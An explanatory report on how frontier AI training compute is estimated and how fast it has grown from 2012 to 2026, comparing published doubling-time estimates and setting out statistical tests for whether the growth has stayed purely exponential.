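# The doubling time of frontier AI training compute, 2012 to 2026, and whether its growth has been purely exponential

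## Training compute, how it is estimated, and what a doubling time is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most models today are neural networks, which use large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input (such as some text) into an output (such as a guess at the next word). Training consists of repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far off its outputs are, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the operations can be counted. Networks with more parameters need more operations per example, and longer training uses more examples, so both increase training compute.

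Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Papers often write "FLOPs" both for this amount of work and for the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At the start of December 2026, the highest estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 3,000 times as much, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the online data publisher Our World in Data.

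For the largest models, training compute has doubled roughly every five to six months since 2012. Growth has been purely exponential only if that doubling time has stayed constant, in which case a forecaster can reasonably extend the past trend. Checking whether it has requires good data, and every data point is an estimate. Even developers estimate the FLOP of their own runs rather than measure it directly, as *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) stresses, and their practices differ widely from paper to paper.

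### Counting operations

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, with introducing the two standard estimation methods in 2018. One method starts from the model's design and the amount of training data.

Take a language model. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network makes a forward pass, in which every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That comes to 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and it costs about twice as much. The reason appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute that keeps the main database of these figures. Each layer of the network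 has to compute how the error depends on its own weights, and also how the error depends on the layer's input, so that the layer before it can do the same. Each computation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. So the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, and the total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Repeated tokens count each time the model is trained on them. The European Commission (2025) explains both methods in its guidelines on the AI Act, an EU law that places extra duties on models above a compute threshold. In one of its examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens in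 the formula.

The factor of 6 suits dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's blocks, so the estimate should include only the parameters active for that token. Embedding tables are another exception because they hold parameters but do no arithmetic, only looking up a list of numbers for each token. Including them can inflate the estimate for a small model, but hardly matters for a giant one. The original Transformer of 2017, from which today's language models descend, has 213 million parameters and processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps. The simple rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the institute's database, calculates the compute layer by layer instead. It finds 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for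 a forward pass and a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for training. The embedding tables, with about 62 million parameters, account for the gap.

Compute estimates can also differ by a factor of two depending on how operations are counted. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some authors count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as manufacturers do when they state chip speeds.

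### Working from the hardware

Sometimes a developer keeps the size of the model secret but describes the computer. An estimator can then use

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak a run achieves, and it falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs spread over many chips.

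The two methods can be checked against each other on Apertus 70B, an open language model trained on a Swiss national supercomputer. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the simple rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) gives the developers' own count as 6.74 × 10²⁴. The main run also used about 6 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used for most training), or 2.16 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, and each chip has a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At full speed those chips would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁴, and assuming 50% gives 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developers' count implies that utilisation was about 32%. That is plausible, because *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20% to 33% for the 70-billion-parameter version of the next model on the same type of chip.

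The agreement depends on knowing the GPU-hours. The developers also estimated that training such a model would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. Someone who knew only that and guessed 40% utilisation would calculate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the counted figure.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input, because few developers publish it. In one analysis of what drives the growth of compute, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models. Utilisation can also fall outside the usual range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, so an outsider who assumed 40% would have overestimated that run's compute by more than a factor of two. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model.

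For many commercial models neither method works, because the developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware. Epoch AI then estimates compute from cost or test scores. For example, it used Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and recorded a value of 3.4 × 10²⁵. To estimate compute from test scores, it fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. This assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. If it is more efficient, the estimate will be too high.

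### Straight lines and doubling times

Suppose compute grows by the same multiple g every year, starting from C₀. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

On an ordinary chart this curve lies almost flat and then shoots upward, which makes its shape hard to judge by eye. Taking logarithms to base 10 gives

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The right-hand side is linear in t, so pure exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis is one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten in compute. The line's slope is log₁₀ g, measured in OOM per year.

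If training compute grows 5x per year, which is close to the published rates for the largest models, the line climbs log₁₀ 5 = 0.70 OOM per year. Since log₂ 5 = 2.32, compute doubles 2.32 times a year, or once every 12 / 2.32 = 5.2 months.

| Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12.0 | 1,000-fold |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 | 59,000-fold |
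| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 | 1 million-fold |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 | 10 million-fold |
| 7x | 0.85 | 4.3 | 280 million-fold |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 | 10 billion-fold |

When growth is fast, a small difference in doubling time means a large difference in compute over several years. The doubling times for 4x and 5x growth per year are less than a month apart, but over a decade the faster rate yields almost ten times as much compute. Rounding slopes to one decimal place can also obscure differences. The tables of Sevilla and colleagues list a slope of 0.7 OOM per year with a doubling time of 5.3 months in one row and 5.6 in another, and both are consistent with a slope that rounds to 0.7.

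Curvature is the change over time in the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. A pure exponential has zero curvature. If the yearly multiple shrinks, say from 5x to 4x, the line bends downward and the curvature is negative. If the multiple grows, the line bends upward. Growth can slow in this sense and still be very fast, since compute that quadruples each year doubles every six months.

Errors in the compute estimates distort the doubling time only if their proportional size changes over time. If every estimate were double the true value, the whole line would sit 0.3 OOM too high, but the doubling time would be correct. Suppose instead that estimators counted all the compute of the largest models in 2020, but that the share they counted fell steadily to half by 2026. The measured slope would be too low by 0.05 OOM per year, and true growth of 5x per year would look like 4.5x. If the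 undercounting began partway through the period, the chart would show a bend.

### Epoch AI's database and its sets of models

Nearly all published growth rates are based on one database. Sevilla and colleagues started it with 123 "milestone" systems, and Epoch AI has since expanded it. It covers models from 1950 onward and by November 2026 held more than 3,700, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Epoch runs a weekly automated search for new releases, and its staff also look for them. It generally adds major models within two weeks, but lesser ones can take months.

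The first half of the trend since 2012 rests on far fewer models than the second. As of June 2026, the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, but only 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. It had 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

The broadest set in common use is the notable models, of which there were 1,102 in December 2026. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it advanced the state of the art on a recognised benchmark (a standard test), gathered over 5,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, or was historically important. It also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion. In its 2024 analysis of compute trends, Epoch AI set the citation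 threshold at 1,000 and listed no cost criterion. Models that cost more to train tend to use more compute, and expensive models are mostly recent, so adding the cost criterion could by itself steepen the trend a little. Growth rates for "notable models" from different years are therefore not quite comparable.

Studying the leading edge requires a narrower set of models. In this report, a frontier model is one that, when it was released, ranked among the ten largest by training compute of all models released so far, unless another cut-off is given. The threshold therefore rises as models grow.

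Earlier work used a statistical cut-off. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues classed a model as "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from around the same time. They chose this threshold to reproduce a selection they had first made by eye, and acknowledged that other readings of the data were possible. In 2024 Epoch AI replaced this cut-off with the running top ten, which it found simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to small models. Adding a batch of small models to the database lowers the average but doesn't change the top ten.

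On the same data, the old cut-off gave growth of 3.7x per year and the new one gave 5.3x. The size of the top group matters much less, since every size from 5 to 20 gave between 5.1x and 5.5x. That size has also changed. Epoch AI's database page defined frontier models as the top ten in July 2026, and by November Epoch AI was using the top five. Its pages now also use "large-scale" in a new sense, for any model above 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that GPT-3 had already passed in 2020.

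The record series is the narrowest set, containing only the models that used more compute than any before them. It shows how large the largest model is, but Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to it because outliers are likely to dominate. A single very large project can set a record that stands for years. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. By one estimate the researchers cite, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute three years later. The series is also short, with just 26 record-setters found between 1952 and 2022 after leaving out AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master.

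### Error bands and missing entries

Each entry in the database has a confidence label, which since June 2024 has represented a 90% interval, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The label applies to the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests.

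The "confident" label covers models whose developers disclosed the details, and models where the only guess was a utilisation rate within the normal range. MedBERT, a medical language model, is "likely" because its developers reported training it for one week on one chip but did not report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is "speculative" because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

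These bands are wide. If compute grows 5x per year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 10 about seventeen months. A speculative entry could sit more than two years ahead of or behind its proper place on the trend. These errors have less effect on a line fitted to several hundred models, because independent errors tend to cancel. Sevilla and colleagues compared the two methods for a few papers and thought most of their own estimates were good to within a factor of two. They allowed for this by multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 when they computed their intervals. Errors cancel much less among the most recent frontier models, because there are few of them, many of the developers are secretive, and the errors may share a cause, such as a common assumption about how efficient the leading companies are. A test for curvature depends heavily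 on these recent models.

Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that about half of the notable models lacked an estimate of training compute, and that many of those without one were the newest leading models. The seven largest estimates were all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None was for a model from Anthropic, another leading developer, though its training runs were not necessarily smaller.

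Missing compute estimates are a particular problem for a running top ten. A very large model without an estimate is left out of the set, and the threshold for entry falls, letting in a smaller model. Both effects lower the recent end of the series and could make growth appear to slow. Their size is hard to judge because outsiders do not know how large the missing models are.

### What is hard to count

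Even with complete records, a model's training compute depends on which operations are counted. The usual convention is to count only the final training run, leaving out failed runs, small-scale trials and general research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to a laboratory's total compute use, but it grows at about the same rate as the total if the final runs' share stays about the same.

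Reinforcement learning has made the final training run harder to measure. Developers apply it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers only the training on these attempts. Generating them takes forward passes, which add 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass through a reference model, a fixed copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. If the copy is the same size, the total is 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token.

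Actual costs can diverge from these ratios. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning of one large model, 43.8% of the cost went on generating attempts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on grading. Generating a token should take a third as many operations as training on it, so the near-equal shares suggest that chips run less efficiently when they generate text, or that many attempts never reach the training step. Either way, an outsider who applied one utilisation rate to the whole run would get the wrong number of FLOP.

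This matters more the larger the reinforcement learning stage has become. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that reinforcement learning took 17% of all compute in one open project, not counting the compute used to generate data beforehand. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind said that pre-training had accounted for 90–99% of total compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that compute for reasoning training, which relies largely on reinforcement learning, had since been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI aims to include both stages in its totals, but developers seldom publish figures for the second. The documentation for its database is also slightly inconsistent. It puts fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, in a separate column, while the field description that Our World in Data reproduces defines the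 total as pre-training plus fine-tuning. If the undercount grew along with reinforcement learning, it would make growth in recent years look slower than it was.

Estimates differ on whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this text with GPT-4o took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its totals. The European Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100.

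Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is similar. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives a formula with a term for each activity:

C = 6 × Nₛ × D + 2 × Nₜ × D + 2 × Nₛ × D_gen

Nₛ and Nₜ are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D is the number of training tokens, and D_gen is the number of tokens the student generates. The middle term is the compute the teacher uses to score the training text. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, as do the Commission's rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" and recommends that developers count all the compute they use upstream of the final system. That makes sense for regulators worried about evasion, but in a trend estimate it would count the teacher's training compute again for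 each additional student.

Operation counts also ignore number format. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, 16 or fewer, and chips process the shorter formats faster but less exactly. Epoch AI and the Commission both count an operation as one operation whatever the format. In a survey of the hardware behind published papers, Epoch AI found that average peak speed in 2018 was 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, nearly twelve times as much. Most models before 2019 were trained with 32-bit numbers, and large models have since moved to shorter formats. Part of the recorded growth in FLOP therefore comes from this switch, as well as from more or better chips. The switch adds to growth only while it is under way, so it can bend the trend even when spending on hardware grows at a steady rate.

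## Estimates of the doubling time from 2018 to 2026

Published estimates of the doubling time of training compute range from about three months to more than two years. The extremes come from short series or unusual selections of models. Estimates that use data from around 2010 onward and cover either all notable models or the running top ten fall between 5.0 and 5.9 months.

Most of the estimates use the same method. An analyst plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date, fits a straight line by least squares (the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points) and converts the slope into a doubling time. Several analyses then use a bootstrap to measure how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. This means drawing 1,000 new samples from the list of models, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and refitting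 the line to each. The middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% interval. These intervals do not account for the analyst's choice of period and type of model, which affects the estimate more than sampling variation does.

### The published figures

The first widely used estimate appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, as a quotation preserved by the research project AI Impacts shows.) Their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers 15 systems, from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, to DeepMind's game-playing systems of late 2017. They chose fairly well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to allow an estimate. They aimed to estimate each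 system's compute to within a factor of 2 or 3, but gave no uncertainty interval for the growth rate.

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of 11.5x per year, which OpenAI rounded to about tenfold. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. Almost four years after OpenAI published the 3.4-month figure, Lohn and Musser (2022) still used it as the baseline for their cost projections in *AI and Compute*, although GPT-3 had needed less than a fifth of the compute that figure implied.

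Sevilla and colleagues used far more data, 98 models from 2010 to early 2022, and found a doubling time of 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2). Starting in 2012 instead gave 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7). Before 2010 the doubling time was about 21 months, though that estimate is based on only 19 models.

They also fitted a separate line to the models they classed as large-scale, a group that begins with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) in a fit to 16 models, and every 10.7 months (7.9 to 25.6) in a fit to 19. Lowering the cut-off to include more models gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months. They warned that with so few models the apparent slowdown could be noise.

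By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. It found that their training compute grew 4.1x per year up to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), doubling every 5.9 months. For frontier models over the same period, it found growth of 5.3x per year (4.9x to 5.7x), doubling every 5.0 months. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as 4x to 5x per year, or a doubling time of 5.2 to 6.0 months.

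The same analysis covered three companies separately, keeping only models that ranked in the top ten of a company's own releases. Training compute for these models grew 5.3x per year at OpenAI from August 2017 (2.5x to 10.2x), 4.9x at Google DeepMind from July 2012 (3.8x to 6.1x), and 7.1x at Meta from July 2015 (4.8x to 10.1x). These intervals are wide, and all three include 5x. OpenAI's rate is 10.9x if only the five flagship GPT models are counted, but the interval runs from 4x to 63x, which is too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

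Epoch AI later refitted the trend for notable models with data up to September 2025. Its results table gives growth of 4.7x per year (4.3x to 5.2x) for 428 models, while the headline on the same page gives 4.4x. Epoch AI does not explain the difference on that page, but the two rates imply doubling times only about a week apart.

Two estimates were current at the start of December 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), a doubling time of 5.2 months. The estimate covers the running top five language models, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold in that time. That is 13.3 doublings, which would take 5.8 years at the estimated rate, consistent with the period. Our World in Data reported on 2 December that the compute of notable models had grown roughly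 4.3-fold a year since 2010. It used Epoch AI's data and gave no interval.

The table converts growth factors into months, and months into growth factors, where the source gives only one of them.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 selected large systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 | none given |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 (95%) |
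| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale (16 models) | Sept 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale (19 models) | 2016–2022 | 2.2x | 10.7 | 7.9–25.6 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 | 5.5–6.4 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier (top ten) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 | 4.8–5.2 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 | 3.3–4.2 (90%) |
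| Epoch AI, data to 2025 | Notable | 2010–Sept 2025 | 4.7x | 5.4 | 5.0–5.7 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, Nov 2026 | Top five language models | 2020–2026 | 5x | 5.2 | 4.6–6.0 (90%) |
| Our World in Data, Dec 2026 | Notable | 2010–2026 | 4.3x | 5.7 | none given |

### Why OpenAI's estimate was so fast

Amodei and Hernandez happened to measure a period of unusually fast growth. AlexNet's developers trained it on two GPUs in under six days. Four years later, Google's neural architecture search project, which used one network to design others, ran 800 GPUs for 28 days. By OpenAI's count it used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. A lab can quickly increase its number of GPUs 400-fold when it starts from two, but doing so again over the next four years would have taken 320,000 GPUs for a single project.

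Sevilla and colleagues checked this by fitting their own data over the same period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. They had 31 models for these years, about twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The choice of period can therefore account for most of the gap between OpenAI's 3.4 months and the 5.7 months they found for 2012 to 2022. However, five years of data give an imprecise estimate, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months that includes the 5.7-month figure.

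The choice of systems also affected the estimated doubling time. Over the same five years, training compute doubled every 3.0 months among the seven models that the researchers classed as large-scale, and every 4.5 months among the other 24. OpenAI's selection favoured systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so it gave more weight to the faster group. But not every system in it set a record. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2013, used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet. A very small system near the start of a series makes the fitted line steeper, as does a very large one near the end.

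According to OpenAI, AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so these two systems alone nearly reproduce the published rate. AlexNet's training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI's data up to September 2025 give a figure for AlphaGo Zero of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times lower than the earlier one, with no explanation of the change. It may reflect a different treatment of self-play. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to self-play, the games it played against itself to produce its training data. With the lower figure, the average doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be 5.8 months.

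OpenAI's fast rate does not depend entirely on this one system, though. The largest model in the same data by the end of 2017 is GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Compute doubled every 3.5 months on average in the four years between AlexNet and GNMT, but that was not the normal rate for the years that followed.

### How outliers and short periods affect the other estimates

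The AlphaGo systems also help explain the slowest estimates. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov (2021) that found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020 and pointed out that GPT-3 used only slightly more compute than AlphaGo Zero. In Sevilla and colleagues' own large-scale series, the AlphaGo systems come near the beginning, so their high compute flattens the trend line. AlphaGo Zero had the opposite effect in OpenAI's series, where it made growth look faster. Sevilla and colleagues also found that growth among record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 was faster when they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

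A longer period and more models make such outliers less important. When Epoch AI fitted a single line to frontier models from 2010 to 2024, it got 5.26x per year with the two AlphaGo systems and 5.30x without them. (They matter much more to the question of whether growth slowed around 2018.)

Estimates over short periods can still be unreliable when they include many models. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models up to December 2017 and 4.5 months after that, but 5.7 months for the two periods together. The combined estimate is slower than both because the two periods' trend lines were fitted separately and don't meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, presumably because the later sample includes many more small models. This drop makes a single line through all the data rise more slowly than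 either separate line.

Recent growth rates are hard to estimate precisely. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x per year, almost the same as the long-run rate. But the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, which is equivalent to a doubling time between 20 months and 3.4 months, the same as OpenAI's estimate at the short end.

### Notable models and frontier models

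Training compute has grown 5.3x per year for the largest models and 4.1x per year for notable models as a whole, so the gap between the two fitted lines widened about fortyfold from 2010 to May 2024. Companies with large budgets kept scaling up, while many researchers continued to produce notable work with very little compute. Epoch AI lists Swift, a drone-racing system from August 2023, at 5.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a ninth of what AlexNet used eleven years earlier. GPT-4, from the same year as Swift, used about 400 million times as much compute as Swift did.

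In Epoch AI's fit of 428 notable models, publication date explains 60% of the variance in the logarithm of compute. The slope is still estimated fairly precisely because the fit includes so many models. The slope describes the trend for typical notable models well, but it is a poor guide to how much compute any single model used, and it is not the growth rate of the largest training runs.

The estimate for notable models was 4.4x in 2022, 4.1x in 2024, 4.7x with data to 2025 and 4.3x at the end of 2026. These changes don't show that growth slowed, sped up and slowed again, because each figure is an average going back to 2010, and one more year of models should move it only a little. Epoch AI also kept adding older models and changed its criteria for notability. The latest figure, 4.3x, is at the lower end of the previous fit's interval of 4.3x to 5.2x.

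### How language models caught up

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x per year from June 2017 to May 2024 (7.4x to 12.2x), a doubling time of 3.7 months. This is the fastest rate in the table after OpenAI's. Epoch started the series with the Transformer because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier notable language models. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had also found that compute grew faster for language models, though the difference was smaller. The doubling time was 4.8 months for language models and 6.0 months for vision models, and the intervals overlapped.

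Language models grew so fast because most of them started far below the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, training OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image classifier released a month earlier, took almost 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 used more compute than any other model in the data up to then, nearly three times as much as the runners-up. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, compute grew 17,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 months. At least one earlier language model, Google's GNMT, was very large, but it came out nine months before the series begins.

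A simple calculation shows how much difference catching up can make. Suppose the frontier grows 5x per year, and a group of models starts 100 times below it and reaches it seven years later. The group has to match the frontier's growth and also close a 100-fold gap, so its average growth is

5 × 100^(1/7) ≈ 9.7x per year

This is close to the measured 9.5x, although the starting gap of 100 is only an illustration. Once the group reaches the frontier, it has no gap left to close, and its largest models can grow only as fast as developers can enlarge the largest training runs.

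Epoch AI found that growth in training compute for the ten largest language models at any given time slowed around the middle of 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, although the slowdown could have begun anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. After that, compute grew about 5.0x per year (interval 3.1x to 7.3x), close to the long-run rate for the frontier.

The current figure of 5x per year for language models comes from a series that starts in 2020, when most of the catch-up was over. Starting the series in 2017 would mix catch-up growth with the growth that followed and give a higher rate. That rate would fairly describe how quickly developers scaled up language models, but it would exaggerate the growth of the largest training runs in AI as a whole.

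### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

Comparing two models provides a rough check on all these fits. The first is AlexNet, which Epoch AI dates to 30 September 2012. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations, and at 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the two GPUs and their running time. Epoch AI uses the first figure. The second model is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for which Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two models are 168 months apart.

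(9.4 × 10²⁶) / (4.7 × 10¹⁷) = 2.0 × 10⁹

log₂(2.0 × 10⁹) = 30.9 doublings

168 months / 30.9 = 5.4 months per doubling

Training compute grew two-billion-fold, or an average of 4.6x per year. That rate is between the two current estimates of 4.3x for notable models and 5x for top language models.

Errors in either figure would change the result only slightly, because the growth spans 31 doublings. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were three times too high, the average doubling time would be 5.7 months, and if it were three times too low, 5.2 months. AlexNet was not quite the largest model of its day, but this also makes little difference. A Google system from July 2012 that learned to recognise objects in unlabelled images used slightly more compute, about 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and starting from there gives 5.6 months.

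Two endpoints give only the average growth rate between them, which many different paths could produce. If compute had doubled every 4 months until September 2018 and every 7.4 months after that, it would have reached the same level in September 2026 as if it had doubled every 5.4 months throughout. Distinguishing a steady exponential from one that slowed down requires data on the models in between.

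## How to test whether growth is purely exponential

The simplest test is to fit a curve that can bend, then check whether the bend is larger than chance would explain. The analyst starts from the usual straight-line fit to the logarithm of compute and adds a squared term:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + bt + (κ/2)t²

Here t is time in years, and least squares gives the values of a, b and κ. The growth rate at time t is the slope of the curve:

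d(log₁₀ C)/dt = b + κt

So b is the growth rate at t = 0, and κ is the curvature, which is zero for a pure exponential. (Writing the last coefficient as κ/2 makes κ the curvature itself rather than half of it.)

Suppose t = 0 is the start of 2019, b is 0.70 OOM per year and κ is −0.02. Growth then slowed from 0.84 OOM per year (6.9x) at the start of 2012 to 0.56 (3.6x) at the start of 2026, and the doubling time lengthened from 4.3 to 6.5 months. The choice of origin doesn't affect κ, but placing it mid-period makes b the growth rate at a date with plenty of data on both sides.

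To test whether κ is zero, the analyst divides the estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If the true curvature is zero and the errors are independent, the ratio follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of models. With 100 models, a ratio beyond ±1.98 would turn up by chance 5% of the time. The analyst can instead fit the data with and without the squared term and compare the sums of squared residuals (RSS):

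F = (RSS of line − RSS of curve) / (RSS of curve / (n − 3))

F is exactly the square of the t ratio, so the two tests always agree.

### How precisely the data can measure curvature

Suppose n models are evenly spaced over T years, with independent errors of standard deviation s around the trend. Measure time from the middle of the period, so that t runs from −T/2 to T/2. By symmetry t² is then uncorrelated with t, and the standard error of the coefficient on t² is s / √(n × variance of t²). Over the period, t² averages T²/12 and t⁴ averages T⁴/80, so

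variance of t² = T⁴/80 − (T²/12)² = T⁴/180

Since κ is twice the coefficient on t²,

standard error of κ = 2 × √180 × s / (√n × T²) ≈ 26.8 s / (√n T²)

With scatter of 0.4 OOM (a factor of 2.5) over 14 years, the standard error is 0.0055 for 100 models and 0.015 for 14. The formula treats the dates as continuous, but this makes little difference even for a short series. For 14 models released one year apart, the formula gives 0.0146 and an exact sum gives 0.0148.

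Real scatter is often larger than 0.4 OOM. The prediction errors Epoch AI reported for its 2024 fits imply scatter of about 0.7 OOM for frontier models and 1.8 OOM for notable models. For each level of scatter, the last column of the table gives the slowdown that a 5% test would detect only about half the time, assuming growth averages 5x per year.

| Models | Scatter (OOM) | Years | Standard error of κ | Slowdown detected half the time |
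|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 14 | 0.0055 | 6.0x to 4.2x |
| 14 | 0.4 | 14 | 0.015 | 8.4x to 3.0x |
| 100 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.0096 | 6.8x to 3.7x |
| 330 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.014 | 7.7x to 3.3x |
| 36 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.072 | 12x to 2.2x |

Notable models outnumber frontier models by more than three to one, but they are so scattered that they give a less precise estimate of curvature. The length of the series, T, matters most, because the standard error falls with the square of T. With five years of data, at the same rate of about seven models a year, a slowdown from 12x to 2.2x could easily go undetected.

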